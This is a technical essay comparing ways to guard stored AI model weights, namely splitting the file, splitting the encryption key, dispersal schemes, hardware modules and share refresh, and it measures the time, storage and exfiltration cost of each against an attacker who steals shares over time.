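If the loading machine has a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it can fetch 2 TB in 27 minutes, but the three Shamir shares take 80 minutes. If the sites' connections are the bottleneck instead, the loading machine can save time by fetching from three sites at once. The last column assumes that each site can send 10 gigabits per second and that the loading machine can receive all three streams at full speed.

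| Approach | Loading machine limited to 10 Gbit/s | Each site limited to 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the file (Shamir) | 80 min | 27 min |
| Ramp scheme, p = 1 | 40 min | 13 min |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 27 min | 9 min |
| Sharing the key, one copy | 27 min | 27 min |
| Sharing the key, three copies | 27 min | 9 min |

In Giuliari and Wüst's tests of parallel fetching, their system took 10.0 seconds on average to fetch and rebuild a 1 GB file with ten servers and a threshold of six. Fetching an unprotected copy from the same storage network took 13.1 seconds. They attribute the difference to each server sending only a sixth of the data, and to the reader asking all ten servers and using the first six answers. With three or five servers, their system was slower than fetching the unprotected copy.

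For an owner who insists on perfect secrecy, the Shamir times are too low. Such an owner can't send shares over a connection that relies on a cipher, so couriers have to bring three shares on disks to the loading machine every time the weights are loaded, and loading takes as long as the slowest courier's trip.

Decryption is fast enough to keep up with these networks. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) timed AES decryption of a 300 MiB block of weights on a server with an ordinary processor. It took 0.055 seconds, or about 5.6 GB per second, so a 2 TB file would take six minutes. The machine can start decrypting the file before all of it has arrived.

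The software around the cipher can be much slower than the cipher itself. In the same test, loading the block took 0.41 seconds, mostly spent copying data within memory and converting it for use in Python. A model with 32 billion parameters took 112 seconds to load into vLLM, a popular program for running language models, compared with 7.6 seconds unencrypted. At that rate, a 2 TB file would take almost an hour. Zhu and colleagues plan to remove the redundant copying. Once loaded, the model ran at almost normal speed.

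Recent benchmarks rarely time Shamir's scheme on long files, though it has a reputation for being slow. Rebuilding a parameter from three shares takes three multiplications and two additions. Recovering dispersed data takes the same number per parameter if every fragment combines several pieces of the data. Giuliari and Wüst's laptop could recompute missing pieces and decrypt the result at 33.8 gigabits per second. A 10-gigabit connection delivers enough Shamir shares to rebuild only 3.3 gigabits of weights per second, so a well-written program should have no trouble keeping up.

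Splitting the file takes longer than splitting only its key, because the owner has to wait about nine hours for 4 TB of physical randomness, both when first making the shares and at every refresh.

### Is five times the storage too much?

An owner who already keeps five full copies of a 2 TB weight file can replace them with five Shamir shares and gain secrecy without using more disk space. Each share is as large as the file, so both arrangements take 10 TB. The usual complaint that sharing the file multiplies storage therefore applies only to owners who would otherwise keep fewer copies.

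A site with a full copy can load the model by itself, while a site with a share has to obtain two more shares from elsewhere. Shares therefore can't replace the five copies if those exist so that five data centres can each serve users. If the copies are backups, the owner can lose four of them and still recover the model, but can lose only two shares. An owner who only needs to survive two losses would keep three copies rather than five, so for them Shamir's scheme adds 4 TB.

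Even then, storing the shares costs little compared with training the model. PRIVATE.ME's *xSentinel*, a product page from a company that sells data-splitting software, puts the cost of training a leading model at more than $100 million. If storage costs $1,000 per terabyte, a deliberately high guess, Shamir's scheme costs $10,000 and Krawczyk's $3,330. The difference is less than 0.01% of the training cost.

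Storage costs could matter to an owner who keeps many versions. For a thousand saved versions of 2 TB each, the difference would be $6.7 million under the same guess. But few owners would need the strongest protection for every intermediate version, and they could secret share the final weights themselves and only the encryption keys for the rest. For a single model, the time to collect 6 TB, the supply of random numbers and the burden on the holders are better reasons to hesitate about sharing the whole file than the price of disks.

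### POTSHARDS, an archive without encryption

Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2007) built POTSHARDS, an early complete archive that splits the data itself. Two earlier systems, PASIS and GridSharing, had used or proposed secret splitting, but POTSHARDS also dealt with finding the shares after decades and replacing an archive that fails. It was meant for records such as medical files and family documents, which might have to stay secret for longer than any cipher stays secure.

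POTSHARDS splits each piece of data twice. The client's computer first uses a one-time pad to make two fragments, both needed to recover the data, and then splits each fragment with a 2-of-3 Shamir scheme. The client spreads the six resulting shares, called shards, over independently run archives so that no archive has enough to recover anything. Each shard is as long as the original data, so storage grows sixfold. A 2 TB weight file would take up 12 TB, plus whatever the archives add for repairs.

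A thief needs at least four shards, two from each fragment. But if the archives lose two shards of the same fragment, the data can't be recovered, so the double split is guaranteed to survive only one loss. A plain 4-of-6 Shamir scheme would use the same amount of storage and also require four shards, yet it would survive any two losses. Storer and colleagues preferred two layers because the owner can then adjust secrecy and redundancy separately, and because a thief who completes one fragment gets no help in finding the other.

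The archives use a separate layer of erasure coding across unrelated shards to recover from permanent losses. When an archive fails, the others rebuild its contents at a new site without showing each other their data. Each one adds its contribution and a random block to a running total, then passes the total on. It also sends the random block directly to the new site, which removes all the random blocks from the final total. In a test with eight archives, this method recovered a failed archive at 14.5 MB per second.

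Normally the owner keeps an index of which shards belong together. Each shard also contains an approximate pointer, in case the index is lost. The pointer is a range of identifiers that includes the next shard in the group. An owner who proves their identity to every archive can collect all their shards and follow the pointers in a loop to find the right combinations. A thief with one shard has to request every candidate in the range. With ranges of 1,000 identifiers and a threshold of three, Storer and colleagues' formula gives about 500,000 shards on average. Many of the requested identifiers don't exist, which should alert the archives. This deters thieves who have to request shards, but not those who can copy whole disks.

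The prototype was slow. With sixteen archives on a local network, a single client could store data at 0.43 MB per second and retrieve it at 0.50 MB per second. With several clients working at once, the total rose to 2.86 MB per second for storing and 4.66 MB per second for retrieving. At the multi-client speeds, a 2 TB weight file would take about eight days to store and five to retrieve.

These figures are a poor guide to the speed of Shamir's scheme on current hardware. The splitting program was written in Java and ran on Pentium 4 processors, and each client waited for one 750 KB piece to finish before sending the next. The designers planned a faster version in C. Even with the slow program, the network accounted for most of the time once the archives were spread around the world. Collecting the shards for one piece took 0.8 seconds locally and 29.5 seconds over PlanetLab, a busy international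 test network.

### How each approach loses the file

Storer and colleagues avoided encryption partly because keys get lost. They wanted the data to be recoverable from the archives alone, even if its owner had died long ago. They also point out that an archive that adds new encryption on top of old accumulates several keys per file, and a problem with any of them can make the file unreadable.

Splitting the key reduces the risk of losing the weights but doesn't remove it. If three of five officers lose their key shares, the weights can't be recovered, even if three intact copies of the ciphertext survive. It also takes three lost shares to destroy a file split with Shamir's scheme.

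Key shares are easier to protect against loss, however, because they are short. An owner worried about losing three shares could switch to a 5-of-9 scheme, which survives four losses and requires a thief to compromise five holders. The switch increases total storage from 160 to 288 bytes for the key, or from 10 to 18 TB for the file. A holder can also engrave a key share on metal, where malware can't reach it.

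However, nobody may notice that a card holding a key share has disappeared until the owner needs it. Storage systems check their disks routinely, and the owner should arrange similar checks for key shares. If the owner signed the shares, each holder can check theirs once a year without anyone rebuilding the key.

A single wrong bit in a key share makes the whole file unreadable until the owner finds a good share, while a wrong bit in a Shamir share of the file corrupts only one parameter.

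Weights can also be lost to deliberate attacks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ransomware built to destroy AI models. An attacker that the security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer, which uses a language model to run its attacks, broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then deployed ENCFORGE, a program that encrypts the victim's files. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including the common formats for weights and training data, and that it hit every version of the models on shared storage in one pass.

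Sysdig estimated that redoing the training lost since the last clean backup would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. If the training data was on the same machine, the owner has to reconstruct it first. ENCFORGE made the weights unreadable to their owner but didn't threaten their secrecy, because it has no means of copying data out.

Copies and shares protect against ransomware only if the attacker has to break into each site separately, so three copies on the same shared storage would not have helped. Encrypting the weights beforehand would not have helped either, because ransomware can encrypt a ciphertext just as well as a plain file.

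If the sites are separate, an attacker has to destroy n − t + 1 shares to make a file unrecoverable, but has to copy t shares to steal it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three. Raising the threshold to four makes theft harder, but then destroying two shares is enough to lose the file. With plain key sharing, the attacker can instead destroy every copy of the ciphertext, which takes one break-in per copy. The owner can guard against this by keeping more copies than ordinary disk failures would require, without making the key less secret.

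JadePuffer's earlier attack shows the opposite kind of loss. According to ManageEngine's *jadepuffer ransomware*, JadePuffer encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records with a key that it displayed once and never stored. The victim still had the encrypted records but could not have bought the key back, because the attacker no longer had it. Similarly, an owner whose officers lose three key shares still has the encrypted weights but cannot decrypt them.

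### What owners do with weights today

In published guidance and tools, the usual way to protect weights is to encrypt the file and leave the key with a key server. Besides encryption, RAND recommends restricting access, keeping regular backups in secure locations, and checking the weights with hashes and digital signatures. Its list of controls for weights doesn't include splitting either the file or the key.

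Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model on someone else's computers without showing them the weights. It relies on a secure enclave, an isolated part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage, and a key management system holds the key. To load the model:

1. The enclave sends the key system a document, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program running inside it. The document includes a temporary public key.
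2. The key system checks the document against its policy.
3. If the program is an approved one, the key system encrypts the weights' key under the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave decrypts the key and then the weights.

Checking the signed document is called attestation. It ensures that only approved programs on suitable hardware get the key, but it doesn't require a quorum of people to agree. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this could fail if the key system runs in the owner's cloud account. An attacker who takes over just one administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to give themselves access, and have the key system decrypt the weights.

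The owner could instead run the key system on their own machines or inside the enclave, but both are harder to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key system offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. If it has to be connected by hand, each key release involves a person. The owner could strengthen this step by splitting the system's master key among five officers and requiring three of them to start the system.

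Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite an earlier RAND report that recommends generating and storing the key inside the enclave for the most dangerous models. This keeps the key away from administrators, but some enclaves have no permanent storage. One workaround is to leave the enclave running and keep the key in its encrypted memory. If that enclave failed and nobody had another copy of the key, the encrypted weights would be lost. People could hold shares of the key as a backup, but the owner would have to let those shares leave the enclave.

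The CryptoTensors file format could work with split keys without any changes. It extends Safetensors, the format many open models use, and encrypts each tensor (a block of weights) under its own random key. A single master key encrypts those keys, and the file's header stores the encrypted keys. For a model with 707 tensors, this added only 178 KB. Loading software can still find and decrypt one tensor at a time.

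An owner who wanted to require a quorum would need to split only the master key, though Zhu and colleagues don't propose this. The software fetches the master key from a local file, a web address or a key broker, which is a server that releases keys to machines that meet the owner's policy. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and leave its protection to others. They also consider it safe to publish the encrypted file on public model sites, where any attacker could download it.

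The most recent of these efforts is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for model builders whose customers want to run the weights on their own infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that a key broker sends each machine a single-use challenge. The processor, and where necessary the accelerator, must answer with signed evidence tied to that challenge. The broker seals the key to the machine only if the evidence meets the builder's conditions, and the builder can withdraw access later.

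OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA accelerator and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, so passing its 91 tests confirms the program's logic but not the security of any hardware. Pogorelec also notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar arrangement where the model's provider sets the policy and a broker checks the evidence.

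None of these designs splits the key among people, which is understandable for models in use. A server that restarts overnight can't wait for several people to supply their shares of the key, and secure enclaves also protect the weights in the machine's memory, which threshold custody can't do. Requiring a quorum is better suited to stored copies that aren't in use. Some developers may already split the master keys for those copies, but companies seldom publish how they guard such keys.

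### A vendor that offers to split the weights

PRIVATE.ME advertises xSentinel, which it lists as "coming soon", as a way to split the weights themselves across several storage sites without an encryption key. The company promises information-theoretic security against anyone with fewer than t shares.

The stated share sizes of the splitting method, XorIDA, are incompatible with that promise. PRIVATE.ME's *XorIDA* gives the size of each share as the size of the data divided by t. In its example, a 2-of-3 split of 100 bytes produces three shares of about 50 bytes. With the same split, each share of a 2 TB weight file would be 1 TB.

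Karnin and colleagues proved that a share with perfect secrecy can't be shorter than the file after the best possible compression. Based on compression tests, that minimum is about 1.3 TB, so a 1 TB share is too short for perfect secrecy.

As described, XorIDA pads the data, adds a code for detecting changes, and multiplies the result by a Cauchy matrix. None of these steps mixes in random coefficients. The method is therefore Rabin's information dispersal with the safer kind of matrix, and each share still leaks information about the data.

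PRIVATE.ME's *XorIDA vs Shamir's Secret Sharing* gives a different share size, equal to the length of the secret. Shares that long could have perfect secrecy if the method used enough randomness, but they would take up as much space as Shamir's, so the claimed storage saving would disappear.

Splitting the weights is also slower than encrypting them, according to PRIVATE.ME's figures. The company reports 33 milliseconds to split one megabyte and 28 milliseconds for AES in the same comparison. At that rate, splitting 2 TB would take about 18 hours. For anything longer than one or two kilobytes, PRIVATE.ME recommends encrypting the data with AES and splitting the key.

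## What does an attacker gain who copies the data first and reaches a quorum later?

If the owner does nothing in between, an attacker who copies the stored data and later compromises three of the five holders gets the whole model under every approach. The approaches differ in what the attacker can read along the way, how many break-ins the attack takes, and how much data must leave each site.

### Stage by stage

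Suppose the owner never changes the shares, key or ciphertext. The attacker copies one storage site on day 0, then breaks into one more place every 100 days. If the holders store the bulk data themselves, the site copied on day 0 is one of the holders and already counts toward the quorum.

| Approach | Readable after one storage site | Readable with two holders | Readable with three holders | Break-ins needed |
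|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the key, ciphertext in one store | nothing | nothing | everything | 4 |
| Krawczyk's scheme, key shares kept apart from fragments | nothing | nothing | everything, given three fragments | 6 |
| Krawczyk's scheme, key shares beside fragments | nothing | nothing | everything | 3 |
| AONT-RS | nothing | nothing | everything | 3 |
| Dispersal alone | a third of the file's bits | two thirds | everything | 3 |
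| Ramp scheme, p = 1 | nothing | half of the file's bits | everything | 3 |
| Sharing the file (Shamir) | nothing | nothing | everything | 3 |

The "nothing" in the first four rows depends on the cipher being secure. In every row, the attacker learns the file's length, and so roughly how many parameters the model has.

With plain key sharing, an attacker who copies the ciphertext on day 0 cannot read it until day 300, when they obtain the third key share and can decrypt it within minutes. Resch and Plank describe encryption as a special case of secret sharing with n = t = 2, where the ciphertext is one share and the key is the other. Sharing the key splits one of those two shares again, so the attacker must take the ciphertext from the store and key shares from three holders.

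An attacker needs three break-ins to defeat Krawczyk's scheme if each key share is on the same disk as the fragment. If the key shares are in safes and the fragments are at storage companies, the attacker needs six, in any order.

An attacker with three key shares but only one or two fragments can read part of the model, as they could if the cipher were broken. Kapusta, Memmi and Rambaud (2019) study how all-or-nothing processing before dispersal prevents this. Rivest's original method needs at least two rounds of encryption, while the later Bastion scheme needs one.

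AONT-RS gives the same result as Krawczyk's scheme when each server stores a key share beside its fragment. In 2009, O'Whielacronx suggested that encrypting the file, splitting the key and leaving one key share with each server would be equivalent to AONT-RS. Resch replied that his company had considered that design shortly before discovering the all-or-nothing transform, and that he believed the two were similarly secure. The company chose AONT-RS because it was simpler to integrate.

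When the owner shares the file, the attacker has three shares by day 200, 100 days sooner than with plain key sharing. Key sharing loses that advantage if the ciphertext is easy to get. Brian Warner (2009), who developed the storage system Tahoe-LAFS with O'Whielacronx, treats every ciphertext as public. Servers can then copy data among themselves and outsiders can repair it without affecting secrecy. A model owner who does the same should assume that the attacker already has the ciphertext and needs only three break-ins.

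### Why a quorum is always enough

In Bellare and Rogaway's framework, a secret-sharing scheme has one program that makes the shares and another that recovers the secret. The recovery program is deterministic and needs no secret input apart from the shares, so an attacker who has copies of the same shares can run it and get the same file. If the owner shared only the key, the attacker also needs the ciphertext, which they have had since day 0.

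Like the stronger version of Krawczyk's definition, their definition lets the attacker choose each share after seeing the earlier ones, and it guarantees secrecy only while the opened shares fall short of a quorum. It doesn't matter when the shares are opened, because they stay the same from one opening to the next, so three shares opened in three different months reveal as much as three opened in one afternoon.

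This reasoning assumes that the attacker can combine shares copied on different days, which is impossible if the owner refreshes the shares in between. It also assumes that the attacker can copy a whole share and take the copy away. Traffic limits, very large keys and special hardware are meant to prevent this.

### How much data has to leave

A thief needs 6 TB from three holders if the owner shared the file. If the owner shared the key, the thief needs 2 TB once and then 96 bytes. At one gigabit per second, the transfers take this long:

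| Approach | Data to carry out | Total time | In the last break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the file | 6 TB | 13 h 20 min | 2 TB, 4 h 27 min |
| Ramp scheme, p = 1 | 3 TB | 6 h 40 min | 1 TB, 2 h 13 min |
| AONT-RS | 2 TB | 4 h 27 min | 0.67 TB, 1 h 29 min |
| Krawczyk's scheme, key shares beside fragments | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 4 h 27 min | 0.67 TB, 1 h 29 min |
| Sharing the key | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 4 h 27 min | 32 bytes, under a microsecond |

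The last column matters most for detection. With key sharing, the only large transfer happens on day 0, when the attacker can't yet read the data and staff may not worry much about an encrypted copy. The decisive theft is 32 bytes, which fit in a single network packet or a photograph of a card, so a traffic monitor is unlikely to notice it. With file sharing, the decisive theft keeps a gigabit connection busy for more than four hours.

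File sharing also gives the owner three chances to notice a large transfer instead of one. If each transfer has an independent 50% chance of setting off an alarm, the owner has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one of the three. An alarm also works better at a site that seldom sends anything. If a store regularly sends the 2 TB ciphertext to a loading machine, the owner may not be able to tell a theft from another load.

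An alarm during the last transfer may come too late to protect part of the model. Shamir's scheme splits every parameter separately, so if the owner cuts the connection after two hours, the attacker has 45% of C's share and can compute 45% of the parameters exactly.

The attacker can also copy less data by leaving out the least significant bits. With 16-bit shares, each bit of a parameter is the exclusive-or of the matching bits of three shares, after each share has its multiplier applied. If the attacker knows in advance which three holders they will steal from, malware at each site can do the multiplication and drop the last four bits of every result. For BF16 weights, this leaves the sign, the exponent and three bits of the mantissa, which is about the precision of a common 8-bit format. The total falls from 6 TB to 4.5 TB. The same method works on a keystream ciphertext, because each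 of its bits hides exactly one bit of the file, and the attacker then has to copy 1.5 TB instead of 2 TB.

The owner of a shared file can prevent both kinds of partial theft by applying Rivest's all-or-nothing transform before splitting it. Two shares still reveal nothing, whatever the attacker's computing power, and an incomplete third share is useless as long as the transform's cipher remains secure. Compressing the file before splitting it also defeats a thief who drops bits, but it shortens the shares by about a third, which reduces the thief's traffic as much as the owner's storage.

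### Limits on outgoing traffic

Suppose each site limits outgoing data to 10 GB a day. A 2 TB share or ciphertext then takes 200 days to copy out, and a 0.67 TB fragment takes 67. An attacker who can reach only one holder at a time needs 600 days to steal three Shamir shares, but one who controls all three at once needs only 200. The limit does not slow the theft of key shares. It must also exempt legitimate loads, which is easier for a backup loaded once a year than for a model in daily use.

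A limit on outgoing traffic should be paired with a limit on incoming traffic. An attacker who has A's and B's shares can combine them into one 2 TB string and send it to C's machine. If that machine has enough disk space, the attacker can rebuild the model there, reduce it to 4 bits per parameter, and copy out 0.5 TB instead of 2 TB. With key sharing, an attacker who gets the key before the ciphertext can decrypt the model at the storage site and reduce it in the same way before copying it out.

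Network limits also don't apply to an intruder with physical access to a share. If the share is on a disk that reads 500 MB per second, the intruder can copy 2 TB in 67 minutes or take the disk.

*On Forward-Secure Storage* (Dziembowski, 2006) analyses the two-step attack under a limit of this kind. The attacker breaks into the machine that stores a ciphertext, runs any program on it, and takes away a result much shorter than the ciphertext. In Dziembowski's example, the ciphertext is 5 GB and the result 1 GB. Later the attacker learns the key, perhaps by stealing the device that holds it or guessing a password. Dziembowski calls an encryption scheme forward-secure storage if the attacker still learns nothing about the message.

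Ordinary encryption doesn't meet this definition, because an attacker who keeps a tenth of a keystream ciphertext can read a tenth of the file once the key leaks. All-or-nothing schemes don't necessarily meet it either. Dziembowski points out that they assume an attacker who takes some individual bits, while his attacker can first compute anything on the complete ciphertext. In Bastion, for example, the final mixing step uses no secret, so malware at a site with the whole ciphertext could undo the mixing and take only the parts the attacker wants to read later.

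*Incompressible Cryptography*, by Guan, Wichs and Zhandry, extends the idea to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. Under their schemes, an attacker who waits for the key must store practically the whole ciphertext until then. They note that a gigabit connection can carry about 10 TB a day, and that even a government couldn't store that much for each of millions of people. But a thief who wants one model needs to store only 2 TB, which fits on a single disk.

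The storage needed also depends on the length of the message. Guan and colleagues' simplest scheme multiplies the message length by a security factor, and even a factor of 100 would turn a 2 TB file into 200 TB. Yogev and Ben-David (2025) describe this poor ratio as typical of constructions that make minimal assumptions. Another scheme by Guan and colleagues has a ciphertext about as long as the message, but it relies on one of the strongest assumptions in cryptography. Its secret key is also at least as long as the message, so the holders would still have to share at least 2 TB. Branco, Döttling and Dujmović also designed a scheme with a ciphertext about as long as the message.

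None of these schemes helps once the attacker has copied out all the data. With a 2 TB ciphertext and a limit of 10 GB a day, an owner who does nothing is protected for up to 200 days. Assumptions about download speed also become outdated. Dziembowski wrote in 2006 that downloading 1 GB from an average computer could take considerable time, but a gigabit connection does it in eight seconds.

### Making the key large

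If the weakness of key sharing is that 96 bytes are so easy to steal, the owner could use a much longer key. Adi Shamir suggested something similar at a 2013 conference, saying he would like the Coca-Cola recipe to be in a terabyte file rather than a kilobyte one, so that malware couldn't easily send it out.

Big-key encryption does this without having to read the whole key every time. To encrypt a file with, say, a 1 TB key, the owner takes four steps:

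1. Draw a short random value R.
2. Hash R to get about 500 random positions in the big key.
3. Read the bits at those positions, and hash them together with R to get an ordinary short key.
4. Encrypt the file under the short key, and store R next to the ciphertext.

Suppose malware has already sent out 100 GB of information about the big key. The obvious choice would be to copy a tenth of the key and guess the rest, which gets each of the 500 bits right with a probability of 55%. An error-correcting code does better, because it can condense the entire key into a 100 GB summary that predicts every bit with a probability of about 68%. In general, if the thief has carried out a fraction λ of the key's length, the chance of predicting all p bits is about

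2^(−p·w(λ)), where w(λ) = −log₂(1 − H₂⁻¹(1 − λ)).

Here H₂(x) is the entropy of a single bit that is 1 with probability x, and H₂⁻¹ is its inverse for x up to one half. For λ = 0.1, w is about 0.55, so with 500 positions the thief succeeds with probability about 2^−274. If the thief has taken half the key, w falls to 0.168, and the owner needs about 1,500 positions for similar security. Bellare and Dai (2017) found that these reads from slow storage take the most time, and made fewer of them by reading blocks instead of single bits.

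This guarantee assumes that the thief takes information about the key before seeing the ciphertext, so it doesn't cover the two-step attack, in which the attacker copies the ciphertext first. The attacker has R from day 0 and so knows exactly which 500 positions in the big key matter. If the owner split that key byte by byte with Shamir's scheme, the attacker would need at most 500 bytes from each of three holders. The total rises from 96 bytes to 1,500, which is still far too little to notice.

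A big key does protect files the owner encrypts later. An intruder who took 100 GB of the key in March and then lost access can't read a model the owner encrypts in June, but could if they had taken an ordinary 32-byte master key.

The owner could make the last theft large again by hashing the entire big key instead of 500 of its bits. With a 100 GB key, each holder would have a 100 GB share and couldn't compute the hash from that share alone. The thief would have to move about 300 GB between machines. But this variation on big-key encryption would need its own proof. Every legitimate load would also require fetching 300 GB from the holders, and a key share would no longer fit on a card.

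*Intrusion-Resilient Secret Sharing* (Dziembowski and Pietrzak, 2007) describes a scheme that makes each share artificially large, so that an intruder can't easily copy out a whole one. The holders recover the secret by exchanging k short messages, without moving the shares. The scheme uses functions that need little communication in k rounds but a lot in k − 1, so an intruder who takes only a little data at each visit can't recover the secret by going around the holders once. This is the closest any of these ideas comes to protecting the secret after a quorum is compromised. But an intruder who can copy whole shares still gets the secret, and the holders need machines that can work together, so keeping the shares in safes isn't enough.

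### Keeping the key in hardware

A hardware security module is a device that calculates with a key but has no command for exporting it. The owner could give each of the five officers a module that holds a share of a private key, and encrypt the weight file's key under the matching public key. To load the model, a machine sends the encrypted file key to three modules. Each returns a partial decryption, and the three results together give the file key. Cryptographers call this a threshold cryptosystem.

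If an officer's key share is kept in a module, a stolen backup of the officer's computer doesn't contain it. The attacker has to send a request while they have access to the module, and the module can log the request or require someone to press a button. The module's answer also works for only one file, whereas a stolen share of a master key would count towards the quorum for every file under that key.

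But the two-step attacker already has the encrypted file key, which is normally stored with the ciphertext, and so knows what to ask the modules to decrypt. A partial decryption from day 100 can still be combined with others from days 200 and 300. For this one file, it is as useful as a key share and just as short. In principle, the modules could mask their partial decryptions with random numbers that they agree on anew for each session. Partial decryptions from different days could then not be combined, and the attacker would have to control three modules at the same time.

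*Asynchronous Verifiable Information Dispersal* (Cachin and Tessaro, 2004) adds a threshold cryptosystem to dispersed storage and attaches to each file a list of the clients who may read it. Its definition of confidentiality excludes cases where the attacker controls a listed client, since that attacker could request the file. For a weight file, the listed client is the machine that loads the weights. An attacker who controls this machine can send a request that looks legitimate, and the modules will answer unless a person notices that nobody planned a load. The definition also assumes that the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the next holder to corrupt after seeing what the last one had.

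Hardware can also slow the last step. If a module decrypts the weights itself and never releases the file key, the attacker has to pass all 2 TB through it. At 10 MB per second this would take more than two days, but the owner would have to wait just as long every time they load the model.

### One set of holders or two

Keeping the ciphertext and the key shares in different hands helps only if they don't fail together. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each storage site and each key holder while the owner keeps the model. The last column adds a 1% chance of a single event that compromises all of them, such as the theft of an administrator's password that works everywhere.

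| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model | With the single event |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders, each with a fragment and a key share | 0.86% | 1.85% |
| One ciphertext store and five separate key holders | 0.09% | 1.08% |
| Five fragment sites and five separate key holders | 0.007% | 1.01% |

If all failures are independent, separating the fragments from the key shares cuts the risk of theft by a factor of more than 100. With the single event, separation cuts it by less than half. An owner who already has two separate sets should therefore look for what they have in common before adding more holders. If the event opens only the storage sites, for instance because one cloud company runs all five, the risk in the bottom row is still only 0.016%.

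Weaknesses that affect several shares at once are easy to overlook. Five officers may keep their key shares on laptops that the same IT department manages. The loading machine may store the logins for both the fragment sites and the key holders. Warner argues that servers under one company's management are colluding by definition, and that nobody can prove a group of servers is independent, because one party can pose as many. He concludes that secrecy should depend only on the key. Splitting the key brings back the problem of proving independence, although an owner can judge the independence of five people they know better than that of five anonymous servers.

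The owner can also use two separate sets without relying on a cipher. They would combine the file with a one-time pad, then split the pad among one group of five and the result among another, each with a threshold of three. This resembles the two-layer split in POTSHARDS. For the weight file, it would take 20 TB of storage, and a thief would have to copy 12 TB from six sites.

People can undo the separation by storing the key with the data for convenience. In his exchange with O'Whielacronx, Resch cited Tahoe-LAFS's documentation as saying that many users stored the key to their main directory on the same servers as their data. He thought this was less secure than AONT-RS, where the servers at least check who is requesting the data. A key holder who saves a photograph of their card to the company's cloud storage makes the same mistake.

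## Can the owner make stolen data useless before a quorum falls?

An owner who acts in time can make stolen data useless. If the attacker has copied one or two shares of the file, replacing all the shares is enough. If the attacker has the ciphertext, the owner has to destroy the old key, because anyone who ever rebuilds it can read the stolen copy.

Suppose the owner acts on day 150 of the earlier timeline, between the break-ins at A and B, because of an alarm or a scheduled date.

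### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how holders can replace their shares without rebuilding the secret. The holders run a short protocol at the start of each period, such as a week, so an attacker has to obtain t shares within a single period. For a secret kept for five years, a weekly refresh cuts the attacker's available time from five years to one week.

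This defends against a mobile adversary, who may eventually reach every holder, as Alon, Galil and Yung (1995) note in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary*.

The refresh has four steps:

1. Each holder i draws a random polynomial δ_i of degree at most t − 1 whose constant term is zero.
2. Holder i privately sends the value δ_i(j) to every other holder j.
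3. Each holder adds the values they received, and the one they computed for themselves, to their old share.
4. Each holder erases the old share and all the values used in the calculation.

Every added polynomial is zero at x = 0, where the secret lies, so the secret stays the same while all the shares change.

In the toy version of Krawczyk's scheme, the key was 7 and the key shares were values of 7 + 2x + 9x² modulo 17. Suppose the five holders draw 3x + 5x², 11x + 2x², 6x + 14x², 9x² and 8x + x². The refresh then looks like this:

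| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 1 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| From A | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| From B | 13 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| From C | 3 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| From D | 9 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| From E | 9 | 3 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| New share (sum modulo 17) | 9 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

With the usual multipliers, the new shares of A, B and C give 3·9 − 3·6 + 15 = 24, which is again 7 modulo 17. An attacker who copied A's and B's old shares and later gets C's new one computes 3·1 − 3·13 + 15 = −21, which reduces to 13, the wrong key. The attacker can't correct the result without knowing how much the refresh added to C's share. That amount could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key.

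Refreshing the shares greatly reduces the risk from a slow attacker. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each holder in any given month, independently of the others, and the owner keeps the model for ten years. Without a refresh, the attacker has an 84% chance of collecting at least three shares. With a monthly refresh, the attacker must compromise three holders in the same month, and the chance of that happening at any point in the ten years is about 0.12%. These figures are the same for shares of the key and shares of the file.

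### What can go wrong in a refresh

An attacker who has A's old share and sees the values the others send to A can compute A's new share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a holder as compromised in both periods if the attacker controls that holder during a refresh. They also have each holder replace their private communication key before every refresh, because a thief who kept the old key could otherwise decrypt all later messages.

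Encrypting the refresh messages weakens the secrecy guarantee, as it does when the owner first delivers the shares. Herzberg and colleagues prove perfect secrecy only for a refresh without encrypted messages. If five holders share the file, such a refresh would require couriers to carry twenty 2 TB disks each time.

A dishonest holder can destroy the secret. If D's polynomial had a constant term of 4, the new shares would be consistent with each other but give the key 11 instead of 7. Once the holders had erased their old shares, nobody could decrypt the model. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this by having each holder apply a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse to every coefficient, and publish the results. The others can use these results to check that the values they received come from a polynomial with no constant term.

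This check takes few resources for a key, but each published number is at least as long as the coefficient it belongs to. For the 2 TB file, each holder would have to send at least 4 TB of these numbers to each of the other four, adding at least 80 TB to the traffic of one refresh.

The same idea can restore a lost share. If E loses their card, the other holders mask their shares with random polynomials that equal zero at E's position, x = 5, instead of at x = 0. They send the masked shares to E, who can calculate the lost share from them but learns nothing about the other shares.

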